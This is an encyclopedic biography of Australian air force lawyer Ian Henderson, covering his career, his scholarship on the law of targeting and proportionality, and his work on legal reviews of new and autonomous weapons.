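# Ian Henderson: Australian air force lawyer and scholar of the law of targeting

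## Henderson's career as an air force lawyer

Ian Scott Henderson is a legal officer in the Royal Australian Air Force who has written on the law of targeting, which governs what armed forces may attack in war and how much harm to civilians they may cause. He received a doctorate in law from the University of Melbourne in 2008 and published a book on targeting in 2009. He later wrote on drones, on the legal checks that new weapons need before armed forces adopt them, and on autonomous weapons, which can search for and attack targets themselves. In July 2021 he became Australia's Director of Military Prosecutions, the officer who decides which serious disciplinary cases go to military trial. In lists of publications, he is easy to confuse with Stacey Henderson and Christian Henderson, who are also scholars of international law.

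### From cadet to the air operations centre

Henderson joined the air force as an officer cadet in July 1990, while studying law at Monash University in Melbourne. After his articles, the supervised work that then led to admission as a lawyer, he began his first full-time posting in April 1993. Most public information about the next two decades comes from two short biographies, one in the speaker notes for the University of Denver Sturm College of Law's *42nd Annual Sutton Colloquium* (2010) and the other on an undated author page, *Ian Scott Henderson*, on the American law and security website Just Security.

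Much of his early work was in the courtroom. According to the University of Denver Sturm College of Law, he regularly prosecuted and defended in trials under the Defence Force Discipline Act, Australia's code of military offences. When a soldier died in East Timor, he also served as a junior lawyer helping the board of inquiry that examined the death.

He deployed on operations three times, to East Timor in 1999, Afghanistan in 2002 and the Middle East in 2003. In the Middle East he was the senior Australian legal officer in the Combined Air Operations Centre, from which the US-led coalition planned and directed its air campaign against Iraq. This was the posting most closely related to his later writing on the law of targeting.

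### The rules on attacks

The law of armed conflict, which many writers call international humanitarian law, is the body of rules on how war may be fought. It applies to both sides whoever started the war, so a pilot defending a country against invasion has to follow the same rules as the invader's pilots. The Royal Australian Air Force published the second edition of its manual *Operations Law for RAAF Commanders* in 2004, a year after the Iraq deployment. The manual names treaties and custom as by far the most important sources of international law. Custom here means a general practice that states follow because they regard it as obligatory.

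Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains the main written rules on attacks in wars between states. Article 52 limits attacks on objects to military objectives, which must meet two tests. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. Whether an object meets these tests can change within days. For example, destroying a bridge may offer an advantage while a retreating army needs it, but none once the army has crossed.

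Article 51 protects civilians from direct attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under its rule of proportionality, collateral damage, meaning civilian death, injury or damage that an attacker expects but does not aim at, makes an attack unlawful only if it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive". Both the damage and the advantage are forecasts, so a lawyer judges the decision by what the commander knew, or should have found out, beforehand.

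Article 57 turns these limits into duties, known as precautions in attack, for the people who plan and carry out attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break the rules. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Article 36 applies much earlier, while a state is developing or buying a weapon. It requires the state to check whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances, a process called a weapons review.

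Henderson's own job also has a basis in Article 82 of the treaty, which obliges states to make legal advisers available to military commanders. In his foreword to the air force manual, the Chief of Air Force, Air Marshal Angus Houston, called it a starting point for commanders and no substitute for a legal officer's advice.

### From proposed target to approved strike

The biographies give Henderson's title in 2003 but do not mention individual targets. But the sequence of work in a centre of this kind is well established, and an invented example shows where the lawyer takes part. Suppose a telephone exchange carries an enemy army's orders and also serves a town.

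Intelligence staff propose the exchange as a target and assemble a file covering its location, its function, how the enemy uses it and how recent the information is. The legal officer checks the file against Article 52. The file has to show that the army's traffic passes through this building and that cutting it off would help the coalition now, so a label such as "communications site" is not enough. The legal officer also checks whether the building, or anything near it, has special protection, as hospitals and many cultural sites do.

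Verification comes next, and the file often goes back at this stage. If the only photograph is months old, Article 57 may require a newer one, provided the centre has the means to get it. The article requires what is "feasible", and a coalition with reconnaissance aircraft overhead can do more than a force without them.

Planners then choose the type and size of bomb, the fuse, the direction of approach and the time of attack to suit the target, and they estimate the damage to anything nearby. For example, a smaller bomb dropped at night might cut the cables while the offices next door are empty. At this stage the legal officer asks whether another reasonable choice would achieve the same military result with less harm, and whether the country flying the mission may lawfully use the weapon.

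The commander then makes the proportionality judgment. The legal officer sets out what counts as civilian harm and what counts as military advantage. The loss of the town's telephone service may also count as harm if people depend on it to call ambulances. The officer advises whether a reasonable commander could go ahead and checks the proposal against the rules of engagement, which are a government's orders on when its forces may use force and are often stricter than the law. When the estimate of civilian harm passes a set level, the file goes to a more senior commander or to ministers.

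An approved target enters the air tasking order, the daily plan that assigns aircraft, weapons and times. Planning normally starts two or three days before the aircraft take off, which leaves time for argument. If a mobile missile launcher is visible for only twenty minutes, the staff have almost no time to argue and go through the same questions aloud while an aircraft circles. Approval is never final. If a bus convoy stops outside the exchange, anyone who learns of this and can still stop the attack, including the aircrew, has a duty to cancel or suspend it.

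Australia sent fourteen F/A-18 fighters to the 2003 war, and their missions needed Australian as well as coalition approval. Australia had ratified Additional Protocol I in 1991, while the United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. American forces accept many of its rules as customary law, so lawyers from the two countries would have agreed on most targets. They could differ over whether some objects counted as military objectives. The United States has long held that an enemy's war-sustaining economic activity, such as the oil exports that pay for its army, can make an object a lawful target. Most parties to the Protocol read Article 52 more narrowly. An Australian legal officer might therefore have had to advise against sending Australian aircraft to attack a target that American lawyers had cleared. Coalitions allow for such differences by letting each national commander refuse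 missions for that country's forces.

Iraq did not join the Protocol until 2010, so it did not apply as a treaty to the fighting between Australia and Iraq in 2003. This probably made little practical difference, because customary law covers the central rules on targets, proportionality and precautions, and the Royal Australian Air Force incorporates the Protocol into its guidance to commanders on aerial targeting.

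Weapons raised the same problem. Australia had joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States had not. When Australia ratified the treaty, it declared that its forces would not be in breach merely by taking part in operations with a partner that used such mines. The air force manual reprints the declaration. A refusal therefore determined what Australian aircraft dropped, but not how far Australian staff in a shared headquarters were responsible for other countries' strikes. Henderson returned to that question in his book, which describes a way to assign legal responsibility when many people contribute to one decision.

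Australian air force lawyers continued to advise on targeting after the 2003 Iraq war. UNSW Canberra's staff page *Mr Duncan Blake* records that Blake, another former air force legal officer, gave legal support to aerial targeting in Iraq and Syria, served as a military prosecutor and wrote a 2011 article on legal support in Operations Bastille and Falconer, the Australian names for the 2003 deployment and war. The Lieber Institute's *Wg Cdr Janine Fetchik* says that Wing Commander Fetchik advised on targeting in Afghanistan and later with the Australian air task group in Iraq and Syria. Henderson was thus not alone in combining trial work with operational advice. His doctorate on targeting is more unusual, as Blake, whose career is the closer parallel, turned to the law of outer space.

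### Doctorate, teaching and the loan to the Americans

Henderson has published no explanation of why he took up targeting law or, later, weapons technology. Judging by the order of events, the obvious guess is that his experience in 2003 led him to it. By 2006 he had published a paper on Additional Protocol I and the conduct of hostilities, from a regional seminar in Xi'an, China. His doctorate followed in 2008. The publisher's note to his book *The Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2009) lists his degree and his post at the time, then his role in the air operations centre.

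The biographies list his postings in these years without dates, so their timing has to be inferred. He served as a senior prosecutor in the Office of the Director of Military Prosecutions at some point between 12 June 2006, when the office opened, and 2010, when the Denver notes list the posting as past. According to the same notes, he had also left two linked jobs by then, Director of the Military Law Centre and Deputy Director of the Asia-Pacific Centre for Military Law. He still held the second when his book appeared in October 2009.

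By the second half of 2010, Henderson was a Wing Commander on loan to United States Central Command, the American headquarters responsible for operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. He advised on the law of armed conflict and on international and maritime law. During the loan he gave the talk *Drones and the use of force under international law* (2010) at the Denver colloquium; its slides cite web pages consulted in mid-July of that year. According to Just Security, the loan lasted two years, so it must have ended between late 2011 and the second half of 2012.

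In 2011, Henderson became a Member of the Order of Australia in its military division "for exceptional service in the field of military law". By 2012, when he and Alan Backstrom published an article on weapons reviews, he had risen one rank to Group Captain.

After the loan he seems to have returned to his old jobs. Just Security, which began publishing in 2013, lists him as the current Director of the Military Law Centre and Deputy Director of the Asia-Pacific Centre, and describes the Central Command loan as past. Unless the website reused an older text, he held both posts twice, the second time until at least 2013. He was responsible for the legal training of Australian military lawyers and commanders, and for courses given to the armed forces of neighbouring countries.

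By 2015 he held an honorary post as adjunct associate professor at the University of Adelaide alongside his military one. The university's repository includes the article *Emerging technology and perfidy in armed conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015). Little is on record about his postings between 2015 and 2021.

### Director of Military Prosecutions

The Minister for Defence appointed Henderson Director of Military Prosecutions for five years on 1 July 2021, as he wrote in his office's *Report for the period 01 January to 31 December 2021* (2022). The director must be at least an air commodore, or the equivalent in the other services, so he had reached that rank by then. None of the office's reports mentions his writings, but the director is almost certainly the same man as the scholar. The initials "IS", the service and the earlier posting to the same office all match. The Australian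 Department of Defence's list of office holders also gives the director as Air Commodore Ian Henderson AM, and "AM" matches the honour the scholar received in 2011.

The post gave Henderson the authority to make decisions, whereas a legal officer in an air operations centre only advises the commander. Parliament created the directorship to take decisions on serious military charges away from commanders, and the director decides alone. Henderson's prosecutors consider whether the evidence offers a reasonable prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution serves the defence force's interests, chiefly good order and discipline. They must disregard any direction from higher authority about a particular case and any embarrassment the case might cause the government.

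The caseload is small. Henderson counted 89 matters in 2024 in the Office of the Director of Military Prosecutions' *Report for the period 01 January to 31 December 2024* (2025). He directed that 25 not be prosecuted under the discipline code, and sent 29 to trial before a Defence Force magistrate and three to courts martial. The rest went back to lower-level procedures or were carried over to the next year.

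He rewrote the office's prosecution policy in December 2021, after a High Court ruling on the reach of military discipline, and again in January 2024. He signed a third version, the Office of the Director of Military Prosecutions' *DMP Prosecution Policy 2026* (2026), as Air Commodore and Director on 26 June 2026, a few days before his five years were due to end. No later public record of him has come to light, nor has any notice of a reappointment, a successor or a later post.

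## His book on targeting law and his view of proportionality

Henderson's book *The Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2009) almost certainly grew out of his doctoral thesis, since both deal with targeting and he had only a year between them to write something separate. Its first part covers who and what an armed force may attack, and its second covers how to attack a lawful target lawfully. He returned to proportionality in a 2018 article with Kate Reece. In it they took a position on how far an attacker must count harm that an attack causes only indirectly, a question that still divides lawyers.

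### Lawful targets

The book begins with objects. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. An object that meets one test usually meets the other, but not always. For example, a radio mast may carry the enemy's orders, but an attacker who is secretly listening to them may gain nothing by destroying it.

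Morris and Anderson (2018), in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Armed Conflict*, use government buildings to show how an object's nature differs from its use. A defence ministry is military by nature. An education ministry is not, and is a lawful target only while officers plan operations there. A mountain pass can qualify by its location, and a hotel by its purpose, if the army intends to move its headquarters there. If it is unclear whether a normally civilian object, such as a school or a house, is contributing to military action, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

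Many objects, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians. Civilian use does not stop them from being military objectives, but the attacker considers that use later, when assessing proportionality.

Henderson next discusses which people an attacker may target. Members of the enemy's fighting forces may be attacked even while they sleep, unless they have surrendered or are out of action through wounds or sickness. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, but lawyers disagree about when that part begins and ends. A farmer who lays mines at night and goes back to his fields in the morning is a typical hard case.

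The next chapter covers "effects-based operations", in which planners decide what effect they want on the enemy and then choose targets that would produce it. Planners who want a president to give up a war might propose bombing factories that belong to the president's friends. This might work, but pressure on a politician is not a military advantage. In *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Gillard (2018) excludes political and economic benefits from military advantage, along with the weakening of civilian morale. The factories would have to qualify as targets on some other ground, such as making ammunition.

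Henderson also gives a chapter to whether a United Nations Security Council mandate changes which targets are lawful. The reasons for a war normally do not affect the law of targeting. But the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties, and the Council often authorises force for a limited purpose. If it authorised states only to protect a besieged city, they would have to ask whether the mandate covered an attack on a barracks at the other end of the country, even though the barracks is a military objective.

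### Precautions, proportionality and responsibility

Henderson's book covers precautions in attack before proportionality, as planners do. An attack that kills two civilians can therefore be unlawful, even when the target is very valuable, if attacking at a different time of day would have spared them.

Proportionality is harder to apply because its two sides have no common unit. A commander might have to compare the lives of ten civilians with a three-day delay to an enemy division. Henderson and Reece (2018), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, call this an assessment of "disparate values" and say that the test is not mechanical. It requires judgement, and Henderson later considered whether a machine could ever exercise it in his work on autonomous weapons.

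He was firmer about the nationality of civilians, calling it "an irrelevant consideration" in a passage of his book that Gillard quotes in *Some Reflections on the “Incidental Harm” Side of Proportionality Assessments*. In his view, an attacker must give its own citizens the same protection as the enemy's. Gillard agrees and cites a UN commission of inquiry on Syria, which considered the harm to civilians in both government and opposition territory when it assessed a government airstrike that had damaged a water spring.

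Henderson accepts that military advantage may include reducing the risk to the attacker's own forces. Australia takes the same view, and declared when it ratified the Protocol that military advantage includes the security of attacking forces. In 1999, for example, NATO aircraft over Yugoslavia at first bombed from above 15,000 feet, which kept them out of reach of many air defences but made it harder for pilots to identify what was on the ground. If the attacker's safety counts, the military advantage of such an attack includes protecting the aircraft and crews.

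One objection is that the treaty refers to the advantage an attack will bring, whereas keeping pilots safe is a reason for choosing one method of attack over another. Another is that the idea can be taken too far. In *Proportionality in Military Force*, Bohrer and Osiel describe how Western publics' dislike of military casualties has made armed forces more protective of their soldiers, often in ways that increase civilian harm. They cite a proposed Israeli code of military ethics that would always put soldiers' lives first. Henderson's position is more limited, because he treats the risk to soldiers as only one factor, and an attack can still be disproportionate after it is counted.

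The last chapter before the conclusion, "Who owns the bomb?", deals with legal responsibility for shared decisions. In an airstrike, an analyst may interpret the photographs, a planner choose the bomb, a commander approve the strike and a pilot carry it out, and each may know only part of the facts. The problem is clearest after a mistake like the American bombing of the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad in February 1991, which killed more than 400 civilians. American officials said they had taken the building for a military command post and had not known civilians slept there.

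Their duties under Article 57 differ too. A pilot who cannot check the intelligence may be blameless for the choice of target, but not for ignoring a crowd at the door. Henderson later applied the same question to remote and autonomous attacks.

Jürgen Bröhmer, a law professor at the University of New England in Australia, reviewed the book for a military law journal in 2010–11. In the extract that Henderson's publisher quotes, he calls it an excellent study and expects it to be the standard text "for the time being". The extract is promotional and doesn't show whether he also found faults.

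### The reasonable military commander

The article with Reece came out of a panel at an Israel Defense Forces conference on the law of armed conflict. Henderson and Reece start by noting that the treaties do not define the key terms of proportionality and that the courts have done little to explain them. In two early cases, Kupreškić and Galić, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated the rule but did not need to analyse it in detail.

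Henderson and Reece first claim that the standard for a proportionality decision is that of the "reasonable military commander", a phrase that does not appear in the Protocol. This commander is the imaginary person with whom a court should compare whoever made the decision. They stress that the duty itself falls on anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, including a junior pilot, and not only on commanders.

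The standard is often credited to a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor. The committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would put the same relative values on civilian injury and military advantage, and it chose the commander's. *Empathy at War*, a book chapter, dates the expression to the 1970s at the latest, and *The Reasonable Person on the Battlefield* (2024) traces the idea to the Nuremberg trials. In one, the Hostage case of 1948, the judges acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway during his retreat, though they convicted him of other crimes. The Soviet pursuit he feared never came, but the judges considered the situation as it had appeared to him at the time.

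The reasonable commander standard keeps that viewpoint and adds an outside check. A commander who honestly believes that destroying a minor radio post justifies a hundred civilian deaths still breaks the law if no reasonable commander would agree. Reasonable commanders may disagree in a close case, and a court should then accept either answer.

The judges in Galić referred to a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the attacker, rather than to a commander. *Empathy at War* argues that the commander standard invites a court to see the decision from a commander's point of view, so it matters a great deal whose views and interests shape the imagined commander. The chapter also cites psychological research in which power made people less likely to take others' perspective. If this applies to armies, senior officers may be poor at imagining what an attack means for the people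 under it. The commander standard is easier to defend on questions of military fact, such as what a bridge is worth to an army, than on the value of a civilian life, where officers have no special expertise.

### The Old Bridge of Mostar

Henderson and Reece use a case from the Bosnian war to show how a court can misapply proportionality. The Old Bridge of Mostar, built by the Ottomans in the sixteenth century, crossed the river Neretva. In November 1993 the Croatian Defence Council, the Bosnian Croat army, destroyed it with tank fire. The opposing Army of Bosnia and Herzegovina had used the bridge to supply its front line, and Muslim civilians in the besieged eastern part of the city had also relied on it.

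In the Prlić case, six Bosnian Croat leaders stood trial for this and many other acts. The trial judges accepted in 2013 that the bridge was a military target. They found that it was essential to the Bosnian army's units at the front and that its loss made supplying them practically impossible. But they found the damage to civilians "indisputable and substantial". The residents lost routes for food and medical supplies, the humanitarian situation worsened seriously, and the psychological effect was very significant. A majority of the judges held that this harm was disproportionate to the military advantage, with Judge Antonetti dissenting.

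Henderson and Reece find three faults in this reasoning. The judges counted the wrong kinds of harm, because the treaty lists only civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, not inconvenience, irritation, stress or fear. They did not connect the worsening humanitarian situation to any deaths or injuries, which would have counted. And they made no real comparison, but announced the result after strong findings on the bridge's military importance and general remarks about civilians.

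The complaint about the missing comparison is the most convincing. A commander who read the judgment would not learn how much civilian harm would have been acceptable for a target this important, or why this harm was too much. The complaint about the kinds of harm is weaker. Henderson and Reece refer to the inconvenience of using other supply routes, which understates what the judges found in a besieged area that was losing access to food and medicine. People could easily have died as a result. If the judges had found this, Henderson and Reece would have had to include those deaths, since they accept that indirect harm can count.

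Three of the defendants appealed, challenging the finding on proportionality among other things. In 2017 the appeal judges ruled in their favour on a different ground, with Judge Pocar dissenting. They held that destroying the bridge could not in itself be the crime of wanton destruction not justified by military necessity, because the bridge was a military target and its destruction offered a definite military advantage. They did not decide whether the harm to civilians was excessive, or whether fear and lost supplies should be weighed at all. Their ruling does not show that the trial judges were wrong about proportionality, because an attack can serve a military need and still be disproportionate.

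### The dispute over indirect effects

Lawyers call harm that spreads beyond the immediate damage "indirect", "knock-on" or "reverberating". It may come late, as when an unexploded cluster munition injures someone months after the attack. It may also result from effects on other objects, as in one of Gillard's examples, in which an attack cuts the electricity supply, water purification stops and disease breaks out.

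The second claim in the 2018 article is that such effects count only if they are an expected consequence of the attack. Henderson and Reece set no fixed limit of time or distance, but they exclude harm that is too remote for the attack to have reasonably caused it and harm that is "a mere possibility".

Gillard, who wrote about the same conference panel, agrees with them that harm must be foreseeable when the attacker makes the decision, but disagrees about remoteness. The treaty requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct" but does not require this of the harm. In the Chatham House paper, Gillard rejects remoteness as a separate test because its supporters do not explain what it means. She asks instead whether the harm would have happened without the attack. She makes one exception, for harm that results from someone else's conduct and not from the attack's physical effects.

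In one of her examples, the enemy executes people in retaliation for an attack, and their deaths do not count. In another, an attack damages a water plant, and sanctions prevent the country from buying spare parts. The resulting deaths count, even though another government's policy made the harm worse. Under the test in the 2018 article, a lawyer could at least argue that those deaths were too remote.

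They also disagree about mental harm. Gillard sees no reason in principle to exclude it, though she concedes that it is difficult to identify and measure. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a lasting psychiatric illness is much closer to an injury than the stress and fear that Henderson and Reece exclude. Gillard accepts that the treaty does not list displacement as a type of harm, but she would give more weight to the destruction of inhabited homes than of deserted ones, because the residents will have to leave.

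Two years before the 2018 article, Robinson and Nohle (2016), legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross writing in their own names, went further. In *Proportionality and precautions in attack*, they argue that commanders must weigh all reasonably foreseeable reverberating effects, and point out that the loss of a national electricity system may harm far more civilians than the bombs do. They also report considerable support among states and scholars for treating the loss of an object's civilian use as collateral damage in its own right.

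That last point differs most from Henderson and Reece's view. Suppose that destroying the telephone exchange in the earlier example, which serves both an army and a town, cuts off the town for a week. Planners can expect some people to die because they cannot call an ambulance, and both pairs of writers would count those deaths even though planners cannot name the victims. Thousands of other residents would only be unable to ring their relatives, which Henderson and Reece regard as inconvenience and would not count. On the view that Robinson and Nohle report, the loss of the town's telephone service counts even if nobody dies.

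Henderson and Reece's test is harder to apply to harm that is foreseeable but unlikely. Suppose that bombing a power station carries a one-in-five chance of a cholera outbreak that would kill 300 people. That risk should count, even though a lawyer could say that the outbreak is not "expected" because it will probably not happen. An air force that bombs five such stations should expect one outbreak. It is better to discount the harm by its likelihood and weigh it as about sixty deaths. Gillard already treats the likelihood of a military advantage as a factor in its weight. Henderson and Reece could accept the same for harm without giving up their test, provided that "mere possibility" refers only to very small risks.

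States have generally used the language of foreseeability. *Proportionality and precautions in attack* cites in its notes an example from the British military manual, in which burning fuel from a bombed depot may flow into a residential area, and a 2006 declaration on explosive remnants of war, which 76 states adopted by consensus. In 2022 more than eighty states, including Australia and the United States, endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. They promised that their armed forces would take account of reasonably foreseeable indirect effects on civilians. The declaration is not legally binding and does not specify how likely an effect must be before a commander has to count it.

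## His work on legal reviews of new and autonomous weapons

A legal officer advising on an airstrike can normally assume that the bomb itself is lawful, because other lawyers have already checked it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires that earlier check, known as a weapons review. Henderson's main work on the subject is a 2012 article with Alan Backstrom, an engineering quality manager in the car industry, on reviewing weapons too complex for a lawyer to assess alone. They wrote it in a personal capacity, and no public source shows that Henderson conducted official reviews.

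### How a weapons review proceeds

The duty covers new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and begins when a state first studies one. The state must check each one against all the international law that binds it, not only the Protocol. The treaty does not specify who should conduct the review. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a standing committee, a temporary one or a single official may do it, provided they have the necessary legal expertise. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a count of fewer than twenty countries known to review their new weapons. The United States, which never joined, reviews its new weapons as a matter of policy.

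Reviewers first look for a treaty that bans the weapon itself, such as the one banning biological weapons. Some bans depend on what the designers intended. Lasers, for instance, are generally lawful unless their makers designed them to blind people permanently.

If no treaty bans the weapon, the reviewers consider its effects. The Protocol prohibits weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering. It also prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

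Finally, the reviewers consider how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, since a lawful weapon may have unlawful uses. A treaty allows incendiary bombs, for example, but forbids aircraft to drop them on a military objective among a concentration of civilians. Reviewers may therefore approve a weapon with conditions, which commanders must include in orders and training.

### The article with Backstrom

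*New capabilities in warfare* (2013) appeared in *New technologies and warfare*, a 2012 issue of the International Review of the Red Cross, but the journal didn't put it online until April 2013. In it, Backstrom and Henderson joke that people become lawyers because they don't understand maths, engineers because they don't understand English, and soldiers because they understand neither. Their first example is a sword, which a lawyer can review by looking at it. A crossbow is harder to review because a design or manufacturing fault may make it shoot crooked. Longer range magnifies such errors, and a guided missile adds software that the lawyer cannot judge by eye.

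They propose that each profession learn enough about the others' work to talk to them. Engineers need to know which faults could make an attack unlawful. Lawyers need to know how soldiers will use the weapon and what the test results prove.

The article divides an attack into six legal steps: collecting information about the target, analysing it, taking precautions, judging proportionality, directing the weapon's effects at the target, and keeping watch in case the attack has to stop. With an ordinary bomb, people do everything except guide it as it falls. If a machine takes over one of the other steps, a review has to establish whether the machine can perform that step lawfully.

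Backstrom and Henderson distinguish automated weapons from autonomous ones. An automated weapon, such as a mine or a sentry gun, fires when it detects conditions someone set in advance. An autonomous weapon can search for, identify and attack targets, and can learn or adapt as circumstances change. A remotely piloted drone is neither, because a person operates it.

The usual definition has since become broader. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) considers a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, whether or not it can learn. Many weapons that Henderson called automated, including a sentry gun that fires without human approval, are therefore autonomous in today's debate.

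Automated weapons that could recognise their targets could still endanger civilians nearby. Some anti-vehicle mines could distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, but Backstrom and Henderson knew of no weapon that also checked for civilians near its target. Such a mine would explode under an army truck even if a family car were beside it. This restricts where an army may lay the mine, or requires a person to keep watch, but does not make the mine unlawful.

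Their example of a possible autonomous weapon was an American concept for a miniature cruise missile that would circle over an area, find a particular target and either attack it or request permission to attack. They thought most of the engineering could be done within twenty-five years, but considered the autonomous part a serious unsolved problem. States began using similar weapons much sooner. In *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, a doctoral thesis, Copeland cites a UN panel's report of March 2021 on Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya. According to the panel, the drones' users had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator. Copeland calls this the first recorded use of an autonomous weapon in armed conflict, though whether any drone there chose its own target remains disputed.

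The article also covers weapons with new kinds of effects, such as a heat beam that causes intolerable pain until the person moves out of its path. Backstrom and Henderson saw no legal bar to using it in combat, but they wondered how someone who could not see the beam, and was in too much pain to think clearly, would know where to go or how to surrender. They wanted strict rules to stop operators from keeping the beam on a person who had not moved away. The United States had already cleared the weapon in its own review, but other states could not rely on that because their treaty obligations and intended use of the weapon might differ.

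If an attack disabled air traffic control, they would count crashes, injuries and deaths as collateral damage, but not delays or lost business. Henderson defended the same limit six years later in his article with Reece.

### A target-recognition system that learns

The best-known part of the article concerns an imaginary system that scans the battlefield for targets. It learns from targets that people have already approved, rather than being programmed with a full description of a lawful target. Over time, it gets better at discarding unlikely targets and detecting camouflaged ones. Backstrom and Henderson describe three versions of the system.

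In the first, the system shows an operator the likely targets and the operator decides whether to attack. All the raw material, such as images and recordings of intercepted calls, remains available to check.

In the second, the operator still decides but sees only the system's analysis. The screen might show a symbol for a vehicle with one person aboard (99 per cent), a body match to a wanted enemy officer, Colonel John Smith (75 per cent), and a voice match to the same man (90 per cent).

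In the third, the system itself decides whether to attack. Linked to a weapon, it becomes an autonomous weapon.

In the second version, a human operator approves every attack but can only accept the system's two match figures or refuse to act on them. The operator cannot find out whether the voice on the recording came from the driver or from a radio playing in the car, or tell from the figures how likely it is that the man is Smith. The two matches support each other if poor reception and a dirty lens caused the doubts, but both are worthless if the system learned Smith's face and voice from a file on the wrong man.

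*New capabilities in warfare* adopts the view that software which analyses target data and proposes a target is part of the means and methods of warfare, because it contributes to the decision to attack. Weapons reviews should therefore cover such systems even when they have no weapon attached.

### Turning reasonable belief into a number

Software that decides whether something is a lawful target needs a standard of certainty, which the law mostly expresses in words rather than numbers. The judges in Galić referred to what it is reasonable to believe, and Backstrom and Henderson found at least two states whose rules of engagement required "reasonable certainty". They suppose that a programmer turns such a phrase into a figure of 95 per cent confidence. The software would then compare new data with a profile built from past experience and check whether the match meets that figure.

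The sensors are not perfect either, so the programmer has to allow for measurement error:

required match = standard + measurement error

If the error is plus or minus 1 percentage point, the system needs a match of at least 95 + 1 = 96 per cent. If the error is 10 points, it would need 105 per cent, which is impossible. Under this standard, a system whose error exceeds 5 points could never fire by itself, but it could still alert an operator or direct another sensor at the object.

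The calculation assumes that the match score is a true probability, so that about 95 of every hundred objects scoring 95 are what the software reports. But recognition software often gives high scores to wrong answers, especially for things unlike its training examples. The calculation also assumes that the error has a firm upper limit. In practice the error varies with dust, distance and enemy deception, and may be largest when nobody has measured it. No treaty or court has set the threshold of 95, so someone has to choose it. A programmer who writes it into software makes a legal decision that armies usually leave to commanders.

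### Safeguards

Backstrom and Henderson thought that a weapon needed to recognise only some of the targets the law allows it to attack. A commander could limit it to a short list of objects that are military by nature, such as mobile air defence launchers. The weapon might then detect a tank, ignore it and keep searching for a launcher. The army gives up some lawful targets but avoids questions that software handles badly, such as whether an ambulance has lost its protection because the enemy is using it as a command post.

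This advice has since become a proposed rule. In August 2026 the ICRC recommended that a new treaty restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and ban those that target people directly. The ban goes well beyond the 2012 article and would rule out an autonomous attack on Colonel Smith, however good the match. A short list of permitted targets also does not protect civilians near a launcher.

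The other safeguard is human oversight, which has legal value only if the operator adds something, such as by examining the data separately or checking the area for civilians. Pressing a button on seeing an icon marked "hostile" adds nothing. Too much data can prevent the operator from making such checks, so Backstrom and Henderson suggest that the software recommend firing only when no civilian objects are nearby. Otherwise it would show how to hit the target without advising whether to do so, which reminds the operator that they still have to decide.

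They cite an American study of the Patriot air defence system when discussing the danger of simply trusting a machine's output. In the 2003 Iraq war, during which Henderson served in the air operations centre, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard.

### Could a machine learn proportionality?

In 2012 Backstrom and Henderson thought that a machine could not yet be programmed to judge an attack that was expected to harm civilians. They advised using autonomous weapons only in ways that reduced the risk to civilians. But they suggested that a machine might learn this judgement as officers do, by watching others, gaining experience and being corrected in war games. Instructors could keep a system that judged badly on the staff without authority to decide, like a junior officer who never reaches the required standard. They could give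 a system that judged well more autonomy in stages.

In a footnote, they acknowledge the contrary view of the legal scholar Markus Wagner, who concluded in *Taking humans out of the loop* (2011) that autonomous systems will never be able to comply with proportionality.

"Never" is hard to defend, because the legal standard is what a reasonable commander could decide. That standard allows different answers, and nothing in principle prevents a machine from giving one of them. Language models can now write a reasoned proportionality assessment of a described attack, which no program could do in 2012. But writing one from a tidy description is much easier than making one from incomplete sensor data in a battle, so Wagner's doubt is still reasonable as a judgement about weapons in service.

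The comparison with a junior officer also has weaknesses. Instructors can learn a lot about an officer from a few exercises because they know roughly how people reason. A machine may pass the same exercises by relying on some feature of the scenarios that is missing in war. The machine also has little to learn from, because a record of approved attacks shows what commanders did, not whether they were right. An officer's poor judgement affects one unit, but an air force may copy flawed software into a thousand weapons.

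### Testing, reliability and secrecy

The last third of the article, on engineering, is the most practical. A weapon can fail because the specification is wrong, the design does not meet the specification, or the factory departs from the design. Age, storage, weather and terrain can also affect its performance.

*New capabilities in warfare* gives the example of a wrong specification for an anti-vehicle mine, which people are not supposed to set off. Its designers might set the mine to explode under a load of 150 kilograms. A lawyer who read only that specification would approve the mine, even though a child could trigger it. The paper takes figures from a German campaign group, Actiongroup Landmine.de. A boy of eight who weighs 30 kilograms presses on the ground with a force equal to 146 kilograms when he runs downhill in shoes. A barefoot girl of nine who weighs 40 kilograms reaches 167,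 and a running man 213.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something works correctly for a stated period, and they report it with a level of statistical confidence that depends on the number of tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon fails no more than once in 20 uses, a tester needs 59 consecutive trials without a failure. For no more than once in 100, the tester needs 299. Backstrom and Henderson warn that an armed force short of money cannot simply run fewer tests, because the results may mislead. They would restrict the weapon's approved uses until experience in the field raised confidence to the required level.

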